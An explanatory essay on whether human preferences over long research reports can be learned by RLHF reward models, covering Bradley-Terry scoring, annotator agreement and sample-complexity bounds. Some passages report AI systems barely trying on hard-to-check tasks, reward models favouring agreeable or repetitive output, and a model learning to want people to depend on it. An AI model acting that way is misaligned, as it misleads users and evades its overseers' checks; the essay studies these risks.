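# Are human preferences over long, open-ended outputs simple enough to learn reliably?

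## How does an AI system learn what people prefer?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare two outputs for the same request and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their picks, and its predictions then guide the system's training. Developers use RLHF for qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, such as whether an answer is helpful or a story is good. The method only works if preferences are regular enough for a model to learn them from the number of judgements developers can collect. That seems plausible for a two-sentence answer, but it is much less obvious for a long research report or a piece of legal work, because each judgement takes longer and fewer people are qualified to make it.

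The modern form of the method began with very short outputs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and the contractors took three to five seconds over a typical pair. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) later applied the method to text in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used the judgements of about 40 contractors to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which was much better at doing what users asked. People preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

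RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current version November 2026) describes three kinds of training that developers combine once a model has learned to predict text: practice on example answers, training on preferences, and training on tasks where a program can check the result, such as a maths problem with a known answer. No program can check whether a market analysis is insightful, so for work like that developers have to rely on preferences or some stand-in for them.

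### One pair of reports

For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected human choices between 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. One request was for a study of which real breed most likely inspired the Cheshire Cat and what coat and eye colours that breed usually has. For each request, they generated several reports, discarded those with evident factual errors or muddled citations, and kept the best two. They made the choice hard on purpose because a model learns very little from an obviously bad report.

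An annotator with at least a master's degree sees the two reports side by side, in random order, without being told which system wrote which. The annotator reads both in full, considers whether each report answers the user's question and how useful, complete, and coherent it is, and then must pick one, with no ties allowed. Lv and colleagues suggested 10 to 15 minutes per pair, had at least three annotators judge each one, and used the majority's choice as the label. Majority voting makes the labels somewhat more reliable. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier project on short summaries, taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers' own choices from 72% to 77%.

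The result is a preference pair, which consists of two outputs for the same request and a label for the one that people preferred. The label captures little from 15 minutes of reading. It gives no reasons (the annotators wrote a short one, but Lv and colleagues used it only for quality control). It also doesn't show how strongly anyone felt, a limitation that Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out for comparisons in general in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. And the preferred report may still be poor, since, as Lambert notes, it only has to be better than the alternative. Developers accept these limitations because the obvious substitute, asking people for marks out of ten, has its own problems. Different people use the scale differently, and choosing a number takes more effort than choosing the better output.

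### From choices to scores

A reward model takes a request and an output and returns one number, the output's score. Developers usually build it from a language model. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, starts from a language model with 72 billion parameters and adds a simple layer that converts the model's internal representation of the text into the score. The reward model therefore starts with whatever the language model already represents about a report.

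To train the reward model on choices, developers need something that connects scores to choices. The standard answer is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) is the score of report A, and the sigmoid function converts any number to one between 0 and 1, which can serve as a probability. If two reports have the same score, the chance that a person prefers A is 50%. The chance is 73% if A scores 1 point higher and 88% if it scores 2 points higher. Chess ratings work in much the same way, as Christiano and colleagues remark. The difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

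Training then makes the choices that people really made as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

loss = −log P(preferred over rejected)

using the natural logarithm.

| Score of preferred report minus score of rejected report | Chance the model gave to the human choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
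| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |

Suppose the annotators preferred Report 2 on the Cheshire Cat, but the untrained reward model scores it 1 point below Report 1. The loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the parameters so that Report 2's score rises relative to Report 1's. The size of the adjustment depends on the probability the model gave to the annotators preferring Report 1, which is 73% here. Once Report 2 is 1 point ahead, that probability is 27% and the adjustment is much smaller. Because the same parameters score every report, an adjustment for this pair also changes the scores of reports that nobody has compared. The hope is that what the model learns from a few thousand pairs will carry over to the rest.

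The formula's predictions depend only on the gap between two reports' scores. Adding 100 to every report's score leaves every prediction unchanged, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, cautions that a reward model is a proxy, not an absolute measure, and that the Bradley-Terry model is useful because it gives a simple loss, even though it leaves out some of the reasons preferences vary.

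The formula also predicts choices between pairs that nobody compared. If A scores 1 point above B, and B scores 1 point above C, then A scores 2 points above C and people should choose A over C 88% of the time. Ten reports make 45 possible pairs, and ten scores are enough to give a prediction for all 45. However, no set of scores can represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

People sometimes choose the wrong output even when the other is plainly better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, which caps the predicted chance of either choice at 95%. If two out of three annotators choose Report 2, the score gap that best fits their votes is 0.69 points, which corresponds to a 67% chance of choosing Report 2. Majority voting discards this information and treats the pair as if all three had agreed. In the data of Lv and colleagues, annotators were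 unanimous on only 57.8% of pairs.

Developers can also get scores without any preference pairs by prompting a general language model to compare or score outputs. A model used this way is called a model judge. Lv and colleagues use one prompt to tell the judge to name the better of two answers and ignore their order and length, and another to ask for a score from 1 to 10.

### From scores to a better report writer

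Once the reward model exists, the annotators do not have to read every new report. The language model writes reports for fresh requests, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring reports become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from each score:

score − β × log(probability of the output now / probability of the output at the start)

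The penalty grows as the language model becomes more likely to produce outputs that its starting version would almost never have written, and β sets the penalty's weight. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from outputs similar to the starting version's, so its scores for very different outputs are unreliable.

Lv and colleagues used a variant of this method. They used their preference pairs to train a model that writes a rubric (a weighted list of criteria) for each request, rather than one that outputs only a score. A model judge then scored reports against the rubric, and they trained a report-writing system on those scores. The system's overall score on a benchmark of research reports rose from 41.8 to 49.3. A model judge also assigned the benchmark scores, so the increase is only indirect evidence that people would like the new reports better.

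A less demanding way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which generates n outputs for a request and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model unchanged, but it takes the computing time of n outputs to give the user one.

### Measuring how far people agree

A reward model learns from people who disagree with each other, and their disagreement limits how accurate any predictor can be. The simplest measure of agreement is raw agreement, the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same output. Lv and colleagues' annotators had a raw agreement of 71.4%.

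That number flatters them a little, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most agreement above chance that was possible:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 71% agreement and 50% expected by chance, kappa is (0.71 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.42. (Lv and colleagues report 0.428, based on the unrounded 71.4%.) So the annotators got a bit over 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The correction matters most when comparing studies with different set-ups. If people had chosen among four equally popular reports, chance agreement would be 25%, and the same 71% would give a kappa of 0.61.

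Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two people, and Fleiss' kappa measures it among more than two. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure, equal to 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It handles missing labels and graded scales better than kappa does. For both kappa and alpha, 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

Models that predict preferences are usually measured by pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs on which the model picks the output the human labeller preferred. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models generalise to new labellers and got a pairwise accuracy of 69.6%, compared with 72.4% on labellers whose choices were in the training data.

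### Two assumptions behind the method

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) made the case for building AI systems this way before anyone had done it with a large language model, and they stated their assumptions explicitly. The first was that "we can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy." They reasoned that most people learn what others want, and that machine learning handles fuzzy concepts well, such as the visual difference between a cat and a dog, when it has enough labelled examples. They also assumed that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Peer reviewers, for instance, routinely assess research that would have taken them far more work to carry out.

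Whether outputs are easier to evaluate than to produce is a separate question from whether a model can learn people's preferences over them, though people often confuse the two. Someone who couldn't write a novel may find it easy to say which of two novels is better, yet choose in a way that no model could predict from a reasonable number of examples. The reverse can happen with yes-or-no questions, which Leike and colleagues give as an exception to evaluation being easier. Checking a bare "yes" can be as hard as answering the question from scratch, but the preference is simple, since the user just wants the correct answer. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on supervising AI on hard tasks, also separates the two questions. He builds his preferred methods on evaluation being easier than generation, but leaves it to experiment to settle whether a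 model could grasp human values from a few preferences.

Even when judging an output is easier than producing it, judging can take a lot of time. One of the examples in the 2018 paper is an AI system that writes fantasy novels, and Leike and colleagues concede that feedback would be very slow because the user would have to read each novel to the end. They proposed having other AI systems help by summarising the plot or checking how the characters develop.

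### What "simple enough to learn reliably" requires

Leike and colleagues observe that a large enough model with unlimited data could always learn the correct scores, in the extreme case by acting as a giant lookup table. The question is therefore whether a model of realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of data, can learn scores that are accurate enough for their purpose. The claim that preferences are simple enough to learn reliably depends on four assumptions, each of which could be false while the others are true.

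The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one score per output is enough to predict people's choices. Suppose specialists always choose a technical report, newcomers always choose a plain one, and there are equally many of each. The best Bradley-Terry scores for the two reports are then equal, so the model gives each report a 50% chance of being chosen, as it would if everyone chose at random. This matches the group's overall split but is wrong for every person in it. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) describes the single score as a strong assumption for this reason, and also because it rules out circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Casper and colleagues doubt that one score function fits even one person, because a person's preferences shift with context and over time. Earlier, Leike and colleagues set aside differences between people by considering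 a single system with a single user.

Preferences also have to be compact, meaning that a few features or parameters can describe them, given what the learner already represents. A score that adds up four ratings with fixed weights would look compact. Lv and colleagues gave their annotators four criteria for rating reports, but deliberately set no fixed weights, because they wanted the data to show how people trade off the criteria from one request to the next. Even a single criterion may not be compact. A complete report on cat breeds has little in common with a complete report on tax law, so a model that doesn't already know both subjects may need thousands of features to represent "completeness", while a model that does may need only one.

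Third, people must be able to make enough judgements to determine the score. Contractors for Christiano and colleagues could compare at least 700 pairs of clips an hour. At the suggested pace, an annotator for Lv and colleagues compares four to six pairs of reports an hour, so reading all 5,651 pairs three times takes roughly 2,800 to 4,200 hours. Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000, and describes such data as sparse compared with the complexity of what they represent. Longer outputs make it harder to collect enough information to determine the score unless each judgement also teaches the model more, and a single label doesn't obviously do that.

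Finally, the score has to stay useful when a system trains on it. Pairwise accuracy measures how well a reward model judges the kind of outputs that people compared, but training pushes the language model towards whatever scores highest, including outputs unlike any in the preference pairs. A reward model could judge 90% of ordinary pairs correctly and still give its highest score to a bad report among the many thousands generated during training.

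## Why would preferences be simple enough to learn?

Someone comparing two reports on tax law uses their knowledge of English, tax, and what the client probably wants to do with the report. No one expects a model to learn all of that from a few thousand preference pairs. Optimists think a language model has already learned most of it in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. The preference pairs then only have to show which of the things the model already represents matter to readers, and how much. Sceptics think the model still has a lot to learn after pretraining, or that it will fill in what the pairs don't teach with something other than what people want.

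### Arguments for simplicity

Leike and colleagues compared human intentions to fuzzy concepts like "cat", and guessed that a future system able to do a broad range of useful work might have had to learn about fairness, cooperation and what other people believe. If so, explaining what a user wants in terms of those concepts could take much less effort than teaching the concepts from scratch. They also gave a reason for doubt, which is that an image classifier can get nearly every ordinary photograph of a cat right and still fail on one with changes too slight for a person to see. What it has learned mostly, but not entirely, matches the human concept. Cats are also an easy case, because people rarely disagree about which animals are cats.

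Optimists can now point to the many reviews, advice columns, complaints and editors' notes in language models' training data, where people write about what they value. A model that predicts this writing well has to learn what people praise and criticise. But the same text contains many incompatible standards. A journal referee and a marketing manager praise different reports, and a model that has learned both standards still has to infer which one applies.

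Small children know what they want, and notice when they haven't got it, long before they are good at getting it, which suggests that judging outcomes is a simpler skill than bringing them about. But a reward model's task differs from the child's, because it has to predict what other people want.

A reward model can also be cautious. If it gives a low score to any output whose quality is uncertain, it will miss some good outputs but should rarely give a terrible one a high score. This is sensible where mistakes would do serious harm, though it requires a way to detect when the model's scores are uncertain. It also works less well for long outputs, since any two long reports differ in many ways and a very cautious reward model could penalise whatever is original in them.

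### Long from scratch, short given a model

The best-known argument against simplicity is older than large language models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued that human values have many parts, that no short formula generates them, and that leaving out one part can ruin the result. In one of his examples, a system with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Similarly, a reward model that rewards accuracy and clarity but doesn't penalize repetition might give its top score to a report that makes the same good point over and over.

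Yudkowsky's claim is about how long a description of human values would be if it had to start from nothing. A reward model doesn't start from nothing, and Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define a separate quantity for each case:

C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest such program that can also use a trained model's parameters θ

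The difference between the two is the amount of information the model contains about the task. For example, a program written from scratch to get 90% of a set of primary-school maths problems right would have to include the ability to read English, while one that can call a language model may need little more than a good prompt.

Nobody can compute either length exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built working programs and measured their length, which gives an upper limit on the second length. Their programs adapted a language model using compressed training examples, a small set of changes to its parameters, or a compressed prompt. They tried maths, translation and instruction following, with models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. On some of these tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough for strong performance. However, models that had only been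 pretrained sometimes needed programs of megabytes or even gigabytes to reach their best performance. Further training then cut the length by several orders of magnitude.

Yudkowsky could therefore be right that describing human values from scratch takes a long description, and the optimists could also be right that a short one is enough given a good language model. RLHF depends on the optimists' claim. But a short description can still take a lot of data to find, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured only the length of the finished program.

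Each preference label provides at most one bit of information, so the 5,651 labels that Lv and colleagues collected for research reports provide at most 5,651 bits, or about 700 bytes. If scoring research reports took a 151-kilobyte program, the labels could specify less than 1% of it, and the rest would have to come from the language model's existing tendencies or from other training data. The program could be far shorter, since 151 kilobytes is an upper limit for different tasks.

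### What a small scoring layer shows

Optimists take the small size of the layer that turns a language model into a reward model as evidence that preferences are simple. If a layer with a few thousand parameters can compute a useful score from the language model's internal representation, the score must be a simple function of that representation.

The small size of the layer added to a language model to make a reward model is, by itself, very little evidence that preferences are simple. A neural network that rates chess positions can also end in a small layer, even though chess is not simple. Developers also commonly adjust the language model while they train the layer, so much of what the reward model learns may be stored outside the layer. And a layer of any size can produce inaccurate scores. The evidence would be good if developers froze the language model, trained only the added layer,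 and found that the scores predicted people's choices on new kinds of report. That result would show that the preferences are compact given what the language model already represents.

A similar problem affects a more mathematical argument. Gunnar Zarncke (2026), in *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a short forum post, argues that human values can be learned only because they have few dimensions. On this view, evolution could steer behaviour only through a few narrow channels in the brain, and people's values are inconsistent because the channels lose information. To estimate how much a small number of dimensions helps, Zarncke uses a 2004 result by Abbeel and Ng on learning a goal by watching an expert pursue it. The number of demonstrations, m, is sufficient if

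m ≥ [2k / (ε(1 − γ))²] × ln(2k / δ)

Here k is the number of features that the goal depends on, ε is the error that the learner can tolerate (10%), and δ is the acceptable chance of failure (5%). The discount factor γ determines how many steps ahead matter. With these settings the formula gives:

| How far ahead matters | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps (γ = 0.9) | 1.2 million | 212 million |
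| About 100 steps (γ = 0.99) | 120 million | 21 billion |

Zarncke concludes that learning complex values would be hopeless if it took 20 billion samples, but that the number falls by a factor of about 200 if the values have few dimensions. Zarncke expresses confidence in the direction of this effect but not in the exact numbers.

The direction is plausible, but the formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, not the minimum. A learner might need far fewer, so the figure of 21 billion doesn't show that values with 1,000 features are unlearnable. If the formula were a good guide to long outputs, length would matter about as much as the number of features, since going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies every figure by 100.

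The formula also assumes that the learner already has the features and only needs to find their weights. One commenter on the post pointed out that one or a few directions in a language model's internal representation seem to control whether it behaves well or badly across subjects as different as coding and medical advice. Another commenter replied with a closely related objection, that a model probably also has only one or a few directions for "elephant". Yet nobody could explain elephants to an alien who had never heard of them by sending a single 16-bit number, because the number is only useful to a model that already has the concept.

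### The same labels on different language models

If most of a reward model's knowledge comes from the language model it is built on, developers who start from different language models should get different reward models, even with the same preference pairs. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that they do. They studied ten leading reward models built on two families of language model, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as the answer. In earlier work with two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, the Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom".

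Reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", relatively higher, while those built on Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "friends". The effect was medium-sized and held across 54 versions of the questions. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the base models assigned to these words, including in versions that had only been pretrained.

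They then trained their own reward models on small versions of Gemma and Llama, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then stopped. In further runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the gap, and even that did not close the gap between either family and a third one, Qwen. Two reward models still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs, but their developers had used a method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, which may have preserved its biases too.

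These results support the optimists' view that a reward model gets much of what it needs from pretraining. They also show that it can pick up values that did not come from its preference pairs. Few annotators were choosing between love and freedom, so the data did not determine which one a reward model would favor, and the result varied with the base model. Data sets of long reports leave many more such choices undetermined. They are also much smaller, and the one from Lv and colleagues has about a twentieth of the 100,000 pairs needed here. The comparison is loose, because most of the evidence from Christian and colleagues concerns one-word answers and two kinds of value. Searches for high-scoring answers of up to nine word fragments gave similar results, but those answers are still far shorter than a report.

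### Telling what people want from their mistakes

Suppose an annotator compares two reports on a tax question and chooses the longer one, which gives the wrong tax rate on page nine. She may have wanted a correct report and missed the error, or she may have wanted a long report. If she keeps choosing longer reports with errors in them, both explanations still fit, but the second is simpler because the first must also specify which errors she misses.

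Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is general. They describe a person with two parts, a reward function R (what the person wants) and a planner p (how the person turns wants into actions, including any mistakes). Together they produce the person's behaviour, π:

p(R) = π

An observer sees only π and has to work out p and R. Now define a reversed planner, −p, which does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite. It follows that

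−p(−R) = p(R) = π

Someone who wants the opposite of R, and always acts against their own wants in exactly the right way, behaves identically to the original person. Describing this absurd person takes only two more minus signs than describing the original. Another explanation is that the person wants to do exactly what they do and never makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this is close to the shortest possible explanation, because any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and this one contains little else.

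More data would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the true explanation is much longer than the shortest one. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want would have to get thousands of details like this right.

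Yet people work out each other's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that an AI system would need some of these assumptions too. The Bradley-Terry model builds one into reward models by assuming that people are more likely to choose the output they value more, which rules out the reversed person. But it treats mistakes as random, so if an annotator consistently misses errors in long reports, a reward model trained on her choices will learn to give long reports high scores.

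That is the right thing to learn for predicting her next choice, so the result doesn't prevent a reward model from reaching high pairwise accuracy. It matters when developers want the reports she would choose if she had noticed the errors, because testing on more of her choices would not reveal how those reports differ from the ones she does choose. A language model may help, because it has learned from a lot of text in which people point out mistakes and say what they really wanted. Using that text still requires an assumption about when to believe what people say over what they choose, though the assumption seems fairly safe when the error is a wrong tax rate.

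### Do learned preferences carry over to new situations?

A model that learns preferences well from its training data must also apply them to new kinds of output. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares predicted that an AI system's abilities would at some point extend far beyond its training, while its alignment (its tendency to do what people intend) would turn out to be shallow. Optimists expect roughly the reverse because they think judging is simpler than doing and should therefore carry over more easily.

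Lucius Bushnaq, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, defends a version of the pessimistic view in *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026). One of his reasons is that even badly designed training tasks almost always reward capability, but they can easily reward the wrong values. Preference data might, for example, reward agreeableness more than sincerity. Bushnaq does not think the main obstacle is that AI systems will be confused about what their supervisors want.

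His other main reason is that capable systems tend to correct their own errors of skill but not errors in their values. Suppose a model has learned the false rule that most answers to logarithm problems begin with a 2. Sooner or later, a calculation based on this rule causes a visible failure, such as a simulated bridge behaving wrongly, and the model can trace the mistake. A model that has learned to want people to depend on it gets no such signal. It may notice this desire, but its other desires determine whether it wants to change.

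This argument is mostly about what a trained system ends up wanting, so it could be correct even if preferences are compact and reward models predict them well. But part of it applies to reward models too. If a reward model overrates agreeable reports, nothing in the outside world fails, so the error remains until someone notices it. Leike and colleagues therefore recommend collecting new judgements throughout training, so that annotators can correct faults as the system finds them. This gets harder as outputs get longer, and Bushnaq expects his problem to get worse as developers train systems on long, open-ended tasks, where it is harder to foresee what the training will reward.

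### What each side should expect from longer outputs

If the optimists are right, people mostly want the same things from a long report as from a short answer, such as correctness, clarity and usefulness, and a strong language model already represents what these mean in tax law or biology. A reward model trained on short answers should then work fairly well on reports. Replacing its base model with a more capable one should make it more accurate without any new preference pairs. Specialised outputs should be hardest to judge in professions that rarely write down their standards, because the base model would have had little to learn them from.

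If the sceptics are right, a reward model trained on the same number of preference pairs should be less accurate on longer outputs. Leike and colleagues themselves note that a system needs more detail about the user's intentions when the task is more complex. Annotators should also miss more errors in long and technical work, so a larger share of what the reward model learns would be their mistakes. Reward models built on different base models should disagree more about reports than about short answers, because the preference labels determine less of how a report should be judged.

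Sceptics could also cite Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), which describes AI systems as barely seeming to try on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check. Weak or misleading training signals would produce this behaviour. But the description is one user's impression, and less training on such tasks could have the same effect.

Zarncke proposes a more direct test. If about ten dimensions are enough to describe someone's values, a model's predictions of their choices should improve quickly and then level off after around 150 comparisons. The proposal concerns questions about values in general, but researchers could run the test separately on short answers and long reports. If predictions for reports took many more comparisons to level off, that would suggest length adds dimensions, although noisier judgements of long work could have the same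 effect.

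## How many features and how much data does it take to predict preferences?

If ten features describe what people want from a report, a few thousand comparisons could be enough to learn how much each feature matters, but if it takes thousands of features, developers may never be able to afford enough comparisons. Economists and statisticians have worked out how the amount of data needed grows with the complexity of preferences in some idealised cases, and AI researchers have measured how few features it takes to predict real choices.

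### Learning a ranking

Suppose someone has a fixed ranking of 1,000 reports and always chooses the higher-ranked of any two. There are 499,500 possible pairs, but an observer doesn't need to see them all, because choosing A over B and B over C implies choosing A over C. In *Learnability and rationality of choice*, Kalai (2003) proved that a number of examples proportional to the number of options is enough for "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. This means that after seeing a random sample of choices, the learner can very probably predict most further choices drawn in the same way. Kalai also proved that no class of choice rules that treats all options alike is easier to learn in this sense.

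The proportional growth comes from how many comparisons can be independent of each other. Any 1,000 different pairs drawn from 1,000 reports must contain a loop, such as A against B, B against C, and C against A, and a ranking rules out some of the possible results around a loop. A set of 999 pairs can avoid loops, and then every combination of results fits some ranking. A theory's VC dimension (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set of comparisons that could come out in every possible way and still fit the theory, so rankings of 1,000 options have a VC dimension of 999. The lower the VC dimension, the fewer examples a learner needs.

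Preference labels often combine several people's votes, and the majority's choices may not follow any single ranking even if each voter's do. Salant (2007), in *On the learnability of majority rule*, showed that for a committee of three, the number of examples needed still grows only in proportion to the number of options. It also grows at least in proportion to the number of committee members. Kalai (2001), in the discussion-paper version of *Learnability and Rationality of Choice*, conjectured that the combined choices of a large society are never learnable when the learner must predict choices from menus of any size.

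Clear majorities make the problem much easier. If at least 80% of the committee's members agree with each decision, Salant's bound on the number of examples no longer depends on the committee's size. The same is true at 60%, but the bound is about 17 times higher. The committee can also represent one person who has several criteria and picks whichever report wins on most of them.

All of this concerns a fixed list of options, but a developer needs predictions about reports that don't exist yet. *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* (Basu and Echenique, 2020) shows why assuming that a person has a ranking isn't enough to make them. If there are infinitely many options, there can be any number of pairs with no option in common, and some ranking fits whatever the person chooses from those pairs. The VC dimension is therefore infinite, and a learner who knows only that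 the person has a ranking can infer nothing about the next pair. To predict preferences about a new report, the learner has to know what it has in common with the old ones, which means describing reports by their features.

### From features to comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of d known features. People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the learner estimates the weights from n comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the weights is at most

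C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

where C depends on how widely scores can range. It gets larger when some gaps between scores are very wide, because a comparison with an obvious winner reveals little about the weights.

Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. With a hundred times as many features, reaching the same error takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. The table below applies this to research reports, at the pace of about five pairs an hour that Lv and colleagues suggested to their annotators. It assumes, purely for illustration, that 1,000 comparisons are enough for 10 features.

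| Features | Comparisons for the same error | Reading time, one annotator per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 200 hours |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2,000 hours |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 hours |
| 4,096 | 409,600 | 82,000 hours |

The last row is the number of dimensions in the internal representation of Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model. Someone working full time would need about 40 years to read that many pairs.

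Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case, but real preferences may be easier to learn than that. If only a few of the 4,096 features matter, a method that looks for sparse solutions can learn from far fewer comparisons. The bound also assumes fixed features, but adjusting the language model during training changes them. This could produce better features or make the model harder to estimate.

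This bound guarantees a small error only for the kinds of difference that appear in the data. If the two reports in every preference pair are equally repetitive, the weight on repetition can't be learned from those pairs. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with only four options in which a system that always picks the highest-scoring one falls short of the best choice by at least 0.1 points on average, however many comparisons it has learned from. A cautious system avoids this problem by marking down options that the data cover poorly.

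### A toy model of length

Longer reports need more data only if length adds things to learn, and whether it does depends on how the parts of a report combine. Suppose first that a report's quality is the sum of the qualities of its passages:

score(report) = q(passage 1) + q(passage 2) + … + q(passage m)

If the same ten features determine the quality of every passage, the report's features are the totals over its passages, and there are ten weights to learn whether the report has 10 passages or 100. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of their bound for this case, in which people's choice between two whole sequences of steps depends on each sequence's total reward.

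Learning is difficult because all the passages share one label. If Report A beats Report B because six of its ten passages are better, training raises the scores of features found in all ten of A's passages, including the four that were worse than B's. Over many pairs these mistakes cancel out. But if annotators labelled the ten pairs of passages separately, the same reading could produce up to ten bits of information instead of one. So in the additive case a developer doesn't necessarily need more labels for longer reports, but each label requires more reading.

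Now suppose that the value of a passage depends on which other passages are in the report. If every combination can have its own effect, the number of effects grows quickly:

| Passages | Pairs of passages | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |

A report that is ten times as long, with 100 passages instead of 10, has 110 times as many pairs of passages. If each pair needed its own weight, the learner would need about 110 times as many comparisons, and the reports in each comparison would take ten times as long to read.

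Basu and Echenique found a similar contrast between theories of how people choose among gambles. A gamble pays an amount in each possible state of the world. In the standard theory, people value a gamble by multiplying each payoff by the probability of its state and adding up the results. With 10 states, any experiment with 11 comparisons could in principle refute this theory. Choquet expected utility is a more flexible theory in which a combination of states can have more or less weight than the sum of their separate weights. Testing it takes more than 250 comparisons with 10 states, and more than 180,000 with 20. Basu and Echenique also studied a theory in which people have several estimates of the probabilities and judge each gamble by the least favourable one. Its VC dimension is infinite with three or more states, so no amount of data is enough unless the researcher restricts the theory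 further.

Some qualities of real reports are close to additive, meaning that the score for the whole report is roughly the sum of the scores for its parts. Examples are spelling, the accuracy of separate facts in a reference work, and the usefulness of each entry in a list of hotels. Consistency and repetition depend on pairs of passages, but a single rule covers every pair. A model that can already recognise a contradiction needs only one weight, for the number of contradictions, whether it has 45 pairs to check or 4,950. The quality of a mathematical proof isn't additive either, because one invalid step can ruin it, but that rule is also short.

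Interactions between passages are harder to learn when they are specific to one work. A dull remark in chapter 2 of a detective novel may be its best clue by chapter 20, and a definition at the start of a contract can change the effect of a clause 50 pages later. A table of weights for passages can't capture this, so a reward model has to follow the plot or interpret the contract. The figure of 4,950 is therefore a worst case, for a learner that has no information about how passages relate. For a strong language model, greater length may add few weights to learn but make the features harder to compute. Annotators also have to remember the clue in order to reward it.

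### How few features predict real choices?

One way to test whether preferences are simple is to score outputs on a few named qualities and see how well a weighted sum of those scores predicts people's choices. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) did this for answers of several sentences to questions that need an explanation. They assembled 1.3 million human preferences, largely from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. They then scored every answer in a sample of about 5,000 pairs on nine qualities, including completeness, coherence and factuality.

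A logistic regression on the nine scores, trained on about 3,500 pairs, had a pairwise accuracy of 68.3%. GPT-4o, used as a judge that read both answers, got 69.4%, or 69.8% when given definitions of the nine qualities. The nine scores therefore predicted preferences about as well as GPT-4o did, and because the test set had fewer than 1,500 pairs, the small differences could be chance.

However, Jahan and colleagues used language models to produce several of the nine numbers, including coherence and completeness. The regression therefore shows that preferences are simple for a learner that can already judge whether an answer is coherent, but it doesn't show how hard that is to judge. Its weights are also difficult to interpret. Coherence has the largest weight (0.59) and completeness the next largest (0.41), while factuality has only 0.05. Factuality's weight may be low because forum voters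 care a lot about facts but can't check them, or because the two answers in most pairs are about equally factual. Relevance has a negative weight, and Jahan and colleagues suspect this is because long-winded answers scored well on relevance but people disliked them.

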